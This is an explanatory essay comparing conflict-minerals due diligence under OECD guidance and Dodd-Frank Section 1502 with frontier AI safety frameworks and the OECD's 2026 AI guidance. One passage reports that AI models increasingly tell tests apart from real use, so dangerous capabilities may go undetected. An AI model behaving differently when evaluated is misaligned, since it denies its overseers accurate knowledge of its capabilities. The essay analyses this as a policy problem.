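# What conflict minerals due diligence can teach frontier AI risk management

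## Conflict minerals, AI safety frameworks and why they can be compared

Conflict minerals are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold whose mining or trade can finance armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Tin from Peru is the same metal as tin from the DRC, but it doesn't carry the label. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses the term more broadly in its guide *Due diligence essentials for responsible minerals*, to cover any minerals that may finance armed conflict where they are mined and traded. The narrower definition comes from US law. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required certain companies that use the four metals to look into their origin and report what they find. The European Union and the United Arab Emirates have since asked companies to carry out checks too.

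A similar approach is emerging in artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for, the level at which they must act, and what they will then do. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that California and New York have passed laws requiring companies to publish these documents. In both fields, a government that cannot easily inspect a danger asks companies to inspect it and tell the public. The minerals rules are much older, and companies have filed reports under the American one since 2014, so there is a record to learn from. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, calls the results of 25 years of such work on minerals "at best, mixed".

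### From the mine to the manufacturer

About 120 armed groups were active in eastern Congo in 2020, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some are militias of thirty or forty fighters and others have more than a thousand. They make money from mines mostly by taxing the people who work there. Diggers pay a daily fee for access and "security", while pit managers and traders pay monthly. Roadblocks bring in more, because anyone who moves goods has to pass them. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how some armed actors also trade in ore, control the local sale of beer or cigarettes, force miners to work for them, or loot. Units of the Congolese army do these things too. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfered at 55 percent of small-scale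 gold sites and 35 percent of sites for tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3T). But mines are only one of several sources of income. The rebel group M23 took about $27,000 a month just by taxing people who carried goods on foot across one border post into Uganda. The experts GAO interviewed think money from minerals keeps the conflict going, but do not think minerals caused it.

Diggers, most of them working with hand tools, sell the ore to traders, who sell it to exporters. Smugglers take some of it into Rwanda and slip some into the official trade, where it looks like any other ore. The ore then goes to a smelter, a plant that turns it into metal (the word here includes gold refiners). Before smelting, the 3T still carry clues to their origin because they come out of the ground mixed with other rock. After smelting, nobody can tell one mine's tin from another's. The metal goes to makers of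 parts and then to manufacturers. Tantalum ends up in the capacitors of phones and computers, tin in solder, tungsten in drill bits, and gold in jewellery and electronics. There are far fewer smelters than mines or finished products, which makes smelting a chokepoint, the stage at which checks reach the most material at the least cost. Gold fits this pattern least well because it is easier to smuggle and harder to trace.

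### From capability threshold to safeguard

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and drafting letters, so the developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Safety frameworks cover severe risks from the first two categories: a model that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, one that carries out serious cyberattacks, or a system that escapes human control. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

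The core of a framework is an if-then rule. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The developer tests the model and compares the results with the threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, finds this arrangement in most of the policies covered by its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer or tighter security against theft, or else stop. The developer may have to decide without being sure whether the model has crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although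 nobody had shown that they would. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains an early official version of the idea, which it calls "responsible capability scaling", meaning that precautions should grow with what the models can do.

### The logic the two share

Conflict minerals programs and AI safety frameworks are both forms of due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm linked to its business. The United Nations set out the standard version in its 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) summarizes the process as assessing, mitigating, monitoring and communicating. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), an early guide to catastrophic risks, already recommended human rights due diligence for AI, starting as early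 as possible in a system's life.

The reasoning starts from the fact that companies have information regulators initially lack. A manufacturer knows its suppliers and can question them, and a developer knows what went into its model and how the model did in tests. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that impact assessments for algorithms have to rely on expertise and information that only the makers have. In the case of minerals, outsiders had identified about 180 smelters and refiners before companies began to report under the American rule, and the companies' disclosures revealed more than a thousand, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025).

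So the company must look for the risk, even where it would rather not know. A sincere search can still fail. Smuggled ore enters the official trade with papers that seem to be in order. Similarly, AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Next the company must act on what it finds. A manufacturer can press a supplier to change, or it can buy from another smelter. A developer can add safeguards or delay a release. The company then reports on this work.

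The outcome then depends on outsiders, who are supposed to reward careful companies and punish careless ones. Stoop and colleagues write that the American minerals law carried no legal penalty for companies that failed to comply, but exposed them to public naming and shaming. One of its sponsors hoped that consumers and investors would make better-informed choices. In AI, business customers increasingly ask about risk management before they buy, according to the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on independent audits of AI, points out that securities law rests on the theory that forced disclosure improves how companies behave, but that the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. It cites one study in which publishing the results of food inspections made businesses comply better, and other research that found similar schemes ineffective.

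Reliance on company reports seems to be the weakest part of both conflict minerals rules and AI safety frameworks, because outsiders see the report but not the mine or the model. A company that searches hard and reports problems can easily look worse than one that searched a little and found nothing.

### One large difference

An AI developer builds the source of the risk itself, whereas a phone manufacturer is several steps away from the armed group in the supply chain. The manufacturer did not create the group, which may well survive even if the company stops buying Congolese tantalum.

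The OECD's general standard for business distinguishes harm that a company causes or contributes to through its own operations from harm to which it is linked through its business relationships. The phone manufacturer's case is normally the second kind and the AI developer's is largely the first, although much of the harm people fear from AI also requires a user with bad intentions.

The developer therefore has much more control over the danger. It can retrain the model, restrict it or never build it, whereas the manufacturer can only press its suppliers to press theirs. If due diligence disappointed in Congo because the companies were too far from the violence, that failure need not recur in AI. But the developer is also judging its own product, and if it finds fault with its best model, it may have to give up a release on which it has spent heavily. A manufacturer that finds fault with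 a smelter can usually buy elsewhere. Selbst's worry that a company's incentives can undermine an assessment that depends on its good faith applies more strongly to AI developers.

AI developers are also distant from the harms that can occur once their models are in use. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) observes that risks from what customers do with a technology can be harder to predict and control than risks from suppliers. A manufacturer checking for conflict minerals traces purchases that have already happened, while an AI developer has to anticipate uses that nobody may have thought of yet.

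### Three possible outcomes

Both regimes aim to reduce harm. In Congo, that means reducing violence by cutting armed groups' income, and researchers can try to measure the effect by counting violent events before and after a rule. GAO did this for the American rule and found no reduction in violence in the east of the country, though it also found that companies had become more open about where their metals come from. The effect of AI safety frameworks on harm is much harder to measure. People already use AI in cyberattacks and fraud, but a catastrophe that has not happened provides no data, and safety frameworks may not be the reason it has not happened. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Most of the evidence on AI is therefore about whether developers test and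 protect their models better, not whether this reduces harm.

Companies may also produce paperwork without changing their practices. Sarfaty and Deberdt, in *Supply Chain Governance at a Distance*, studied the Responsible Minerals Initiative, the industry association that leads in putting the minerals rules into practice, and concluded that its technocratic risk tools mask what lies beneath them. Critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar fear. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts their argument that developers who assess and report their own risks might comply only on the surface. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue more generally that AI rules will be window dressing at best, and may backfire, if their designers ignore what companies and agencies can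 actually do. Still, paperwork can be useful, since it brought the thousand smelters to light.

Companies may instead withdraw. Stoop and colleagues report that many companies under the American rule stopped buying from the conflict zones because this was simpler than documenting a whole supply chain. This de facto embargo, which no law required, kept the companies' records clean, but many miners lost their income. Withdrawal can also lead to displacement, in which a harmful activity moves to a place, product or company that the rule does not cover. Allison-Hope and colleagues see the same possibility in AI. When one oil company sells a field to another, the risk changes owner but does not shrink. Similarly, when one developer holds back a model, little may improve if a competitor fills the gap.

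Withdrawal should be judged differently in the two fields, however. A company that stops buying Congolese tin is usually avoiding the problem, whereas a developer that holds back a dangerous model may be doing what its safety framework requires. Whether holding it back helps depends on what other developers do next.

### Comparisons in the literature

No published study appears to compare conflict minerals rules directly with AI safety frameworks, so this comparison draws on separate evidence about each. Writers on AI policy have usually looked to other industries. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* discusses steamboat boilers, the American food laws of 1906 and the Red Flag Acts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes its criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where the operator of a dangerous machine must also keep it safe. An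 AI developer is more like such an operator than like a phone manufacturer, but these criteria are less useful for studying a rule that works mainly through disclosure and reputation.

Allison-Hope and colleagues come closer to this comparison. They argue that AI risk management can be based on the UN principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They draw their ten lessons from fields including online safety, financial disclosure and climate reporting, but not minerals.

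The closest official link is the OECD's guidance on AI, which applies the due diligence process the OECD recommends for all businesses to AI companies. For each step, it lists related provisions from other rules, including the EU's AI Act and corporate due diligence directive. The guidance covers suppliers of data and computing power, developers, and the businesses that use their systems. It does not cover the mining of raw materials for AI hardware and refers companies to the OECD's separate minerals guidance instead.

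## The OECD's due diligence guidance for minerals and for AI

The OECD's due diligence guidance for minerals and its guidance for AI both build on its guidelines for multinational companies. The minerals guidance dates from 2011. Eleven African governments, including those of the DRC and Rwanda, helped develop it, along with industry, civil society groups and the UN's experts on Congo. The current edition, *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Supply Chains of Minerals* (OECD, 2016), sets out five steps for companies that supply or use minerals. The steps are voluntary, but American and European laws have drawn on them.

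### Tracing the ore and assessing the risk

A company first looks for "red flags". The obvious one is ore that comes from or has passed through a conflict area. Another is ore from a country that declares more of a mineral than its known reserves could plausibly yield, which suggests smuggling. A company that can't tell whether its minerals come from such a place should go through the steps anyway.

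Step one is to set up management systems. The company adopts a policy on minerals from conflict areas, puts senior staff in charge of it and writes it into contracts with suppliers. It also needs to know what it is buying. Exporters should record the mine, the quantity, the dates, the route and any payments to officials, soldiers or armed groups. They give this information to their buyers, who pass it on to the smelter. Companies further along the chain can no longer trace the ore, so the OECD asks them to find out which smelters they depend on and which countries the ore came from. It also recommends long-term contracts, since they give suppliers more reason to listen to a customer.

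In step two, companies between the mine and the smelter send assessment teams to the mining areas, alone or jointly. The teams find out who controls the mines and roads, and who takes money there. Any reasonable mismatch between what they find and the company's policy counts as a risk. A phone manufacturer checks whether the smelter has investigated the mine properly, rather than investigating it itself.

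### Staying, suspending or leaving

In step three, the company responds to the risk. It can keep buying while the supplier reduces the risk, suspend purchases while that work continues, or end the relationship. A model policy annexed to the guidance largely determines which option the company should choose.

The company must "immediately suspend or discontinue" its dealings with a supplier if there is a "reasonable risk" that the supplier has links to the worst abuses, even if the company has no proof. These abuses are torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment; forced labour; the worst forms of child labour; other gross human rights violations, such as widespread sexual violence; and war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. The same rule applies to direct or indirect support for non-state armed groups, such as supplying ore that has come through a roadblock where a militia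 illegally taxes traders.

The policy gives companies more time when the offenders are soldiers. If an army unit runs the same illegal roadblock, the company draws up a plan with its supplier to address it. If six months pass without significant measurable improvement, the company must suspend or end the relationship for at least three months. The same timetable applies to bribery, false claims about origin, money laundering and unpaid taxes. The policy probably treats soldiers differently from rebels because an army has a lawful role in keeping order near the mines, so its conduct there could be reformed. If soldiers commit torture or another of the serious abuses, the immediate rule still applies, because it covers abuses by any party.

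The OECD wanted companies to keep buying from conflict areas where they could do so responsibly, and the countries concerned to benefit from their minerals. But the "reasonable risk" threshold is easily met in a region where armed groups and soldiers interfere at so many mines. A cautious buyer could follow the policy and still buy very little from eastern Congo. Many buyers left without trying the intermediate options.

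### The smelter's audit and the yearly report

In step four, an independent auditor examines the smelter. The auditor must have no financial ties to the smelter and must not have sold it any other service in the previous 24 months. The audit includes reading a sample of the records, visiting the smelter and some of its suppliers, meeting the assessment team, and consulting authorities, UN bodies and local civil society. The auditor then decides whether the smelter's due diligence meets the standard in the guidance. The auditor is judging the smelter's process, so a smelter could pass even if some smuggled ore had got through.

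One audit serves many manufacturers, and the OECD recommends that they help to appoint the auditors and define the terms through their industry associations.

Step five is a yearly public report. Companies up to and including the smelter publish their risk assessments, and smelters also publish their audit reports. Manufacturers describe how they identified their smelters and judged the smelters' practices. All of them may keep prices and supplier relationships confidential, which is a significant exception because outsiders cannot trace the supply chain without knowing who supplies whom.

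### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

How much a company must do about a harm depends on its part in it. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018), which applies to all industries, explains three kinds of involvement at length. A company causes a harm if its own activities bring it about. It contributes to a harm if its activities bring it about in combination with those of others, or if it causes, helps or encourages someone else to do the harm. The contribution must be substantial. A company is directly linked to a harm if a business relationship is the only connection between the harm and its products, services or operations.

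A company that causes harm must stop and remedy it. One that contributes to harm must end its contribution, help remedy the damage, and use its influence on the others involved. A company that is only linked to the harm must use its influence, but need not provide the remedy itself.

A militia that forces people to dig for tantalum causes harm. An exporter that pays the militia for the ore contributes to that harm, because the payment gives the militia a reason to continue. A phone manufacturer that buys the tantalum three or four companies later is directly linked to the harm, but it may come to contribute if it keeps buying and does nothing about the problem. The OECD gives this warning in a similar case about a company that buys from a supplier of AI training data.

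The OECD also gives an AI example of contributing to harm. A company sells a surveillance system that reads workers' emails, watches them on camera, and flags those who often speak negatively about their employer. A warehouse operator with a record of unlawful union busting buys the system and uses it when deciding whom to dismiss for organising a union. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to be harmful, the product lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning. If a university instead obtained the system for a productivity study and then secretly monitored its own staff, the seller would not be contributing, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect harm.

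A frontier AI developer falls between these two cases. Its model has many harmless uses, and it knows little about most of its users. If one of them used the model to build a weapon, the developer's responsibility would depend mainly on whether it could have foreseen this and what safeguards it had built. A test that reveals a dangerous capability makes misuse foreseeable, so a developer that released the model anyway could hardly claim to be merely linked to the harm. This gives an unscrupulous developer a reason not to test. The OECD partly removes that reason by expecting companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reports about similar systems can be enough to show that misuse was foreseeable.

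### The guidance for AI companies

The OECD published its AI guidance on 19 February 2026, as Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. All OECD members back it, as do 17 partner governments and the EU, according to Abelson and Bijelic in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (2026). Like the minerals guidance, it is voluntary. It has six steps where the minerals guidance has five:

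| Step | Minerals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up management systems | Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems |
| 2 | Identify and assess risks in the supply chain | Identify and assess actual and potential harms |
| 3 | Respond to the risks | Stop, prevent or reduce the harms |
| 4 | Have an independent auditor examine the smelter | Track whether the measures work |
| 5 | Report every year | Communicate what the company has done |
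| 6 | No separate step | Provide a remedy or help to provide one |

The OECD divides the companies it addresses into suppliers, developers and users. Suppliers include chip manufacturers and investors, and developers include businesses that adapt another company's model. A company can belong to several groups. Most of the practical examples are for developers.

These examples make up much of the document, and companies choose the ones that suit them. Each step begins with a table of related provisions from other frameworks. The table for risk assessment, for instance, includes Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tables cover laws, government codes and technical standards, but not the developers' own safety frameworks. They don't show that the provisions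 are equivalent, so a company that complies with one framework has not necessarily complied with another.

The tables do show where the other frameworks cover less. The table for the first step lists 18 frameworks, while the table for remedies lists only seven, which do not include the EU AI Act or the NIST framework. The OECD presents remedies and the involvement of affected people as the areas where its approach adds most.

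### Severe and catastrophic risks

The AI guidance addresses catastrophic risks in several passages rather than in a separate chapter. The OECD lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the high-risk uses of AI, including the possibility that AI makes such weapons easier to design or acquire. Under the guidance, companies should rank risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. A developer facing one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

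The suggested measures resemble those in safety frameworks. A developer that isn't confident it can safely train a model of the planned size could train a smaller one. It can also release a model in stages, restrict who may use it, and protect its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Under the strongest passage, a company should stop developing and deploying a system when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, and should not resume until it can manage the risks sufficiently. If it suspends a system that has proved capable of harm, it should set strict conditions for bringing the system back, and decommission it if no adequate fix exists.

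"Imminent" is a much higher bar than the "reasonable risk" in the minerals policy. A dangerous capability that a developer discovers months before release may not threaten anyone yet, so the developer could argue that it does not have to stop. The cautious ranking of severe risks is a reason to stop earlier, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

### Chokepoints, red lines and deadlines

The AI guidance does include chokepoints, which the OECD calls "control points". These are stages at which relatively few companies deal with many others, and the OECD gives chip manufacturers, foundation models (large models on which others build products) and very large online platforms as possible examples. A business that uses AI can check whether the developer has done its due diligence instead of investigating everyone else in the chain, just as a phone manufacturer can check the smelter.

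The AI guidance, however, lacks the audit that the minerals guidance calls for. It mentions periodic reviews or audits as one way for a company to track its own commitments, and these may be internal. It has no equivalent of the minerals rules that set out what the auditor examines and exclude auditors who have done other business with the company within 24 months. The OECD assumes that control points are usually already subject to audits, public reporting or some form of regulation. If that is wrong for a particular developer, its customers may be relying on checks that nobody has made.

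The OECD concedes that customers may find it hard or impossible to leave a developer of general-purpose AI, because so few exist. Having few companies at a stage of the supply chain makes them easier to check, but it also weakens a customer's threat to go elsewhere. Manufacturers rarely have this problem with smelters, because they can choose among hundreds.

The AI guidance also doesn't list abuses that require a company to disengage. Disengagement is a last resort, for cases where attempts to reduce the risk have failed, where reducing it isn't feasible, or where the harm is too severe. The company must weigh its influence, the importance of the relationship, and the damage that leaving might do. Where it can show real improvement or a realistic prospect of it, staying is often better. These considerations are sensible, and the minerals guidance includes them too. But the minerals policy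 requires companies to disengage in the worst cases, whereas the AI guidance leaves even those to judgement.

The AI guidance doesn't set a fixed deadline for improvement either. It calls for "time-bound targets" and plans with clear timelines, but each company sets its own. The six-month limit in the minerals guidance would suit AI poorly, since a new model can spread widely in far less time and some safeguards may take longer to develop. A deadline for AI would probably have to depend on an event, such as a model's release or the start of the next training run.

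### The dispute over leaving the risks open

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, had pressed for a stronger text for two years and was disappointed with the result. It objects that the guidance does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI or illustrate them in any detail. It also criticises the guidance for not addressing how governments use AI and how repressive ones might misuse it. Trade unions made a similar complaint through TUAC, their advisory committee to the OECD, in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. Petterson reports that the unions wanted concrete recommendations on labour rights across the AI industry and a recognition of collective bargaining.

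The OECD calls its AI guidance "risk-agnostic". It says it avoided committing to particular risks so that the guidance would stay "evergreen" as knowledge and policy change. This reasoning has some merit. A list from 2020 would probably have missed much of what frontier developers now test for, and companies tend to treat a list as complete. Governments also disagree about which uses of AI are dangerous, so it is easier for them to agree on a general process. The OECD planned an online tool with examples for particular risks and users, which it could update more easily than the guidance.

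The criticism is also somewhat overstated. The guidance names a range of high-risk uses, including law enforcement and border control, and tells companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest. OECD Watch itself considers the guidance useful. It credits the OECD with covering matters that many parallel laws and standards miss, and with insisting that companies involve affected people at every step.

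But an incomplete list need not be restrictive. The OECD's overview of the minerals sector describes deforestation, water pollution, forced labour, violence against women and other harms, then adds that the list is not exhaustive. The OECD could have done the same for AI. The case for leaving things open is even weaker for a short list of conditions under which a company must stop. The minerals policy's prohibitions on torture and war crimes have not gone out of date since 2011, partly because the OECD took them from settled international law. AI has fewer settled prohibitions, but serious help with weapons of mass destruction would be an obvious place to start.

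### A dangerous capability found before release

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through much of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The AI guidance would apply as follows.

The developer should already have completed the first step by setting thresholds for the risk it will tolerate, making its board responsible for oversight, planning for emergencies, and giving staff a channel for raising concerns. Setting the thresholds in advance helps because the developer now has a finished model and strong commercial reasons to think them too strict.

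In the second step, the developer consults outside biologists and checks whether its test measures what a novice could do. It also considers theft and misuse by its own employees, both of which can happen before release. Nobody has been harmed, but the developer would probably be contributing to harm if it released the model without adequate safeguards and someone used it in an attack. The risk ranks near the top even if its probability is low, because an epidemic could kill many people and would be irreversible.

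The third step is the hard one because the OECD gives no rule for choosing among the responses it describes. The developer could add filters, admit only vetted users, release the model in stages, go back to a smaller model, or not release it at all. A simpler rule, modelled on the minerals policy, would require the developer to hold the model back at once if there were a reasonable risk that it could give serious help with a biological weapon, and to work on safeguards in the meantime. Several developers followed similar reasoning when they added safeguards as a precaution in 2025. Under the AI guidance, though, the developer may release the model as soon as it judges its own filters good enough.

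In the fourth step, the company keeps testing the filters, watches for attempts to get around them, and records incidents. It may use an outside auditor or its own staff for this work.

The developer then publishes the risk it found, the tests it ran and the measures it took. It can withhold information for security or competitive reasons, and should withhold anything that would help someone make the pathogen. Readers may therefore learn that filters exist without being able to judge whether they work.

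The sixth step applies if harm occurs. The OECD lists compensation, medical care, apologies and the permanent shutdown of the system among the possible remedies. These can do a lot for a worker who unfairly lost a job because of an algorithm, but little for the victims of an epidemic, so managing a risk of this kind depends almost entirely on the third step.

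## The US rule that companies report on conflict minerals

The OECD's due diligence steps for minerals are voluntary, but an American law gave more than a thousand companies a reason to follow them. In 2008 the UN Security Council asked governments to ensure that importers and users of Congolese minerals carried out due diligence. Two US senators, Richard Durbin and Russ Feingold, visited the DRC soon afterwards and later helped to write Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act (Maciá, 2023, *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*). Most of the act concerns banks and financial markets, but Section 1502 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose usual job is to protect investors, to write a rule meant to weaken armed groups in central Africa. The SEC adopted the rule in August 2012, and the first reports were due at the end of May 2014.

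### The three steps

The rule applies to companies that must file financial reports with the SEC, mainly publicly traded ones. A maker of cordless drills, for example, would comply as follows.

The company first checks whether any of the four metals is necessary to how its products work or how they are made. A drill with tungsten in its bits and tin in its solder meets this test. The rule also covers products that the company hires another firm to make.

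The company then has to make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the metals may have come from the DRC or one of its nine neighbours, and whether they came from scrap. The SEC did not prescribe a method, and most companies send questionnaires to their suppliers. If the drill maker has no reason to think its metals came from the region, it describes the inquiry on a short form, Form SD, and stops there.

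If a company has reason to think its metals may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, and may not be recycled, it must carry out due diligence under a recognised framework, such as the OECD's guidance. It tries to trace where the metals came from, who handled them and whether the trade benefited armed groups. It then attaches a conflict minerals report to its Form SD, covering the smelters that processed the metals, the countries of origin and the company's efforts to find the mine.

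The original rule also required the company to sort its products under three labels: "DRC conflict free", "not been found to be DRC conflict free" and, where it could not tell, "DRC conflict undeterminable". An independent auditor had to examine the company's due diligence. Even a drill containing Congolese tin could qualify as "DRC conflict free" if the trade in that tin had not benefited an armed group.

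### A duty to report, not a ban

Section 1502 only requires a company to report what it knows, so a company that discovers its tantalum has funded a militia may keep buying it. The SEC understood Congress to expect that publicity would make it harder for armed groups to profit from the trade, and that losing this money would pressure them to end the fighting.

Maciá sets out the case for choosing disclosure over fixed penalties. If every tainted purchase carried a heavy penalty, companies would avoid risky countries, and honest miners there would lose their customers. Readers of a report can instead consider how careful the company was and how much a very poor country needs the trade. Many buyers left eastern Congo anyway, so the absence of a ban protected the miners less than this argument suggests.

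The law allows for legal penalties, although in practice it has come closer to Stoop and colleagues' description of it as carrying none. A company that fails to file, or files in bad faith, can be liable under securities law, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. In 2014 President Obama also authorized sanctions against companies complicit in threatening peace in the DRC. Maciá found that the government had not used them against any manufacturers or other downstream companies, although some had admitted buying from uncertified sources in the country. This left any punishment largely to customers and investors.

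### The court ruling and the SEC's retreat

The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, challenged the rule in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government could not force a company to declare, to the SEC and on its own website, that its products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". The court confirmed this in 2015.

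The court based its decision partly on a lack of evidence. To compel speech of this kind, the government had to show that the speech would materially reduce the harm. The judges called the idea that a label would reduce armed groups' revenue, and therefore suffering, "entirely unproven". That was a fair description of the evidence at the time, but the test is hard for a new disclosure rule to meet, since nobody can measure the effect of reports that companies have not yet filed.

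The court left the rest of the rule in place, including the inquiry, the due diligence and the report. In April 2014, the SEC's staff loosened the rule further by issuing guidance that companies no longer had to use any of the three labels and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. This gave companies a good reason not to make the claim, since even a company that had traced its metals carefully would have to pay an auditor before it could use the label.

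In April 2017, after the final judgment in the case, the staff went further and announced that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that described only its origin inquiry and left out its due diligence. According to the National Law Review, the acting chair, Michael Piwowar, reasoned that the due diligence requirement existed to support disclosures that the court had found unconstitutional. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because a company also learns from due diligence whether its purchases help armed groups, which is worth knowing whether or not it has to label the product.

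The requirement remains in the rule, however. SEC staff told GAO that the 2017 guidance was temporary and did not bind the commission, which could still act against a company that omitted its due diligence. The staff have left the guidance in place for years.

### The rule's status in 2026

The rule was still in force in mid-2026, with that year's reports due on 1 June. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026*, a note for companies that file, lists no notable regulatory change since April 2017. Most companies still attach the full conflict minerals report, even though the SEC's staff have said they don't have to. Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026*, a law firm's guide, attributes this to habit and to uncertainty about how to apply the 2017 statement. Companies that already have a system for producing the report may think it riskier to stop than to continue.

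On 2 June 2026, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to consider whether he could end the rule, or at least to revise or waive it. The law lets a president revise or waive the requirements for national security reasons. The two congressmen argued that the rule had driven American companies out of central Africa and left the region's minerals to China. They also pointed to the 2025 peace agreement between the DRC and Rwanda, which the United States helped broker.

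Their letter quotes the legal scholar Jeff Schwartz, who concluded in 2016 that the filings did not contain enough information for the law to work as intended. Schwartz blamed the law, the SEC's rules and the companies' efforts. His finding doesn't settle whether to abolish the rule, because a government could instead require better reports.

### What companies filed

The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attribute the decline to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business. Some people in the industry told GAO that companies had also stopped filing because they did not expect the SEC to punish them.

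GAO examined a random sample of 100 filings from 2023 to estimate results for all 1,017, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. An estimated 97 percent of companies reported inquiring into the origin of their metals, and 63 percent reached a preliminary conclusion, up 14 percentage points from 2015. The increase came from companies concluding that their metals might be from the region.

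An estimated 94 percent of companies went on to due diligence, including many that had not reached a preliminary conclusion. The further work often left them less sure:

| Conclusion about the metals, 2023 | Companies after the origin inquiry | Companies after due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| May have come from the DRC or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| All came from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
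| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |

Only about 6 percent of companies skipped due diligence, so some that had ruled out the region after their first inquiry must have stopped doing so after due diligence. The most likely explanation is that companies can base a preliminary answer on what suppliers say, but need evidence about particular smelters and mines for a firmer one.

The law's central question was whether the mineral trade had financed armed groups. Only 15 percent of the companies that carried out due diligence said they could determine this, and all of them said their purchases had not. No other company in the sample reported financing armed groups. Armed groups were still profiting from these minerals, but the filings don't show whether their ore went to other buyers or whether companies in the sample received it without knowing or without saying so.

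None of the 100 companies used the label "DRC conflict free", so none needed an audit. Yet some reported that their metals did not benefit armed groups, which is nearly the same claim. Under the 2014 guidance, a company can make this statement without an audit as long as it avoids the official phrase. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit.

### What "unable to determine" means

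If a company cannot determine the origin of its metals, that alone does not show whether the metals came from militias or whether the company made a serious attempt to find out.

A careful company may still fail to find out where its minerals came from. It may have about a thousand suppliers across many tiers, and its answer can be incomplete if even a few don't reply. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42 percent reported that some had not responded. Other companies receive replies too broad to use. A supplier may list every smelter behind everything it sells, so a drill maker learns about metal that never went into its drills. The drill maker usually can't look up the supplier's own report, because most suppliers don't have to file one.

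Some of the missing information exists, but smelters treat the countries they buy from as a commercial secret. Some audit programmes therefore publish only a combined list of countries for all their smelters, or sort a smelter's sources into high and low risk without naming them. The House committee's leaders point out that even the US Department of Commerce reported that it could not determine whether the minerals smelters processed had financed armed groups.

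But companies also have a reason to say they can't determine the origin of their minerals. Doing so avoids both the fraud suit they would risk if they claimed to be free of conflict minerals and the claim proved false, and the audit they would need if they used the official label. Some of the 62 percent have probably searched hard and reached the limit of what their suppliers know, while others may have stopped once they had enough to fill in the form. To tell the two apart, readers would need to know how many suppliers replied, what the company did about the rest and which smelters it identified. Many reports leave these details out.

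### Smelters found and money spent

The clearest gain was that the list of known smelters grew from about 180 to about 1,040. This made smelters usable as a chokepoint, since nobody can inspect a plant without knowing that it exists. However, only a minority of companies named their smelters: 224 of 1,328 filers in 2014 and 512 of 1,119 in 2018, according to *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024). The average list had 170 smelters, so many companies were paying to discover the same plants.

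People in the industry also told GAO that the rule had made companies pay attention to where their metals came from and had given them a reason to demand answers from suppliers. These people work on compliance and may overrate its value, but the filings offer some support for their view. In 2023, 42 companies reported on cobalt, which the rule does not cover.

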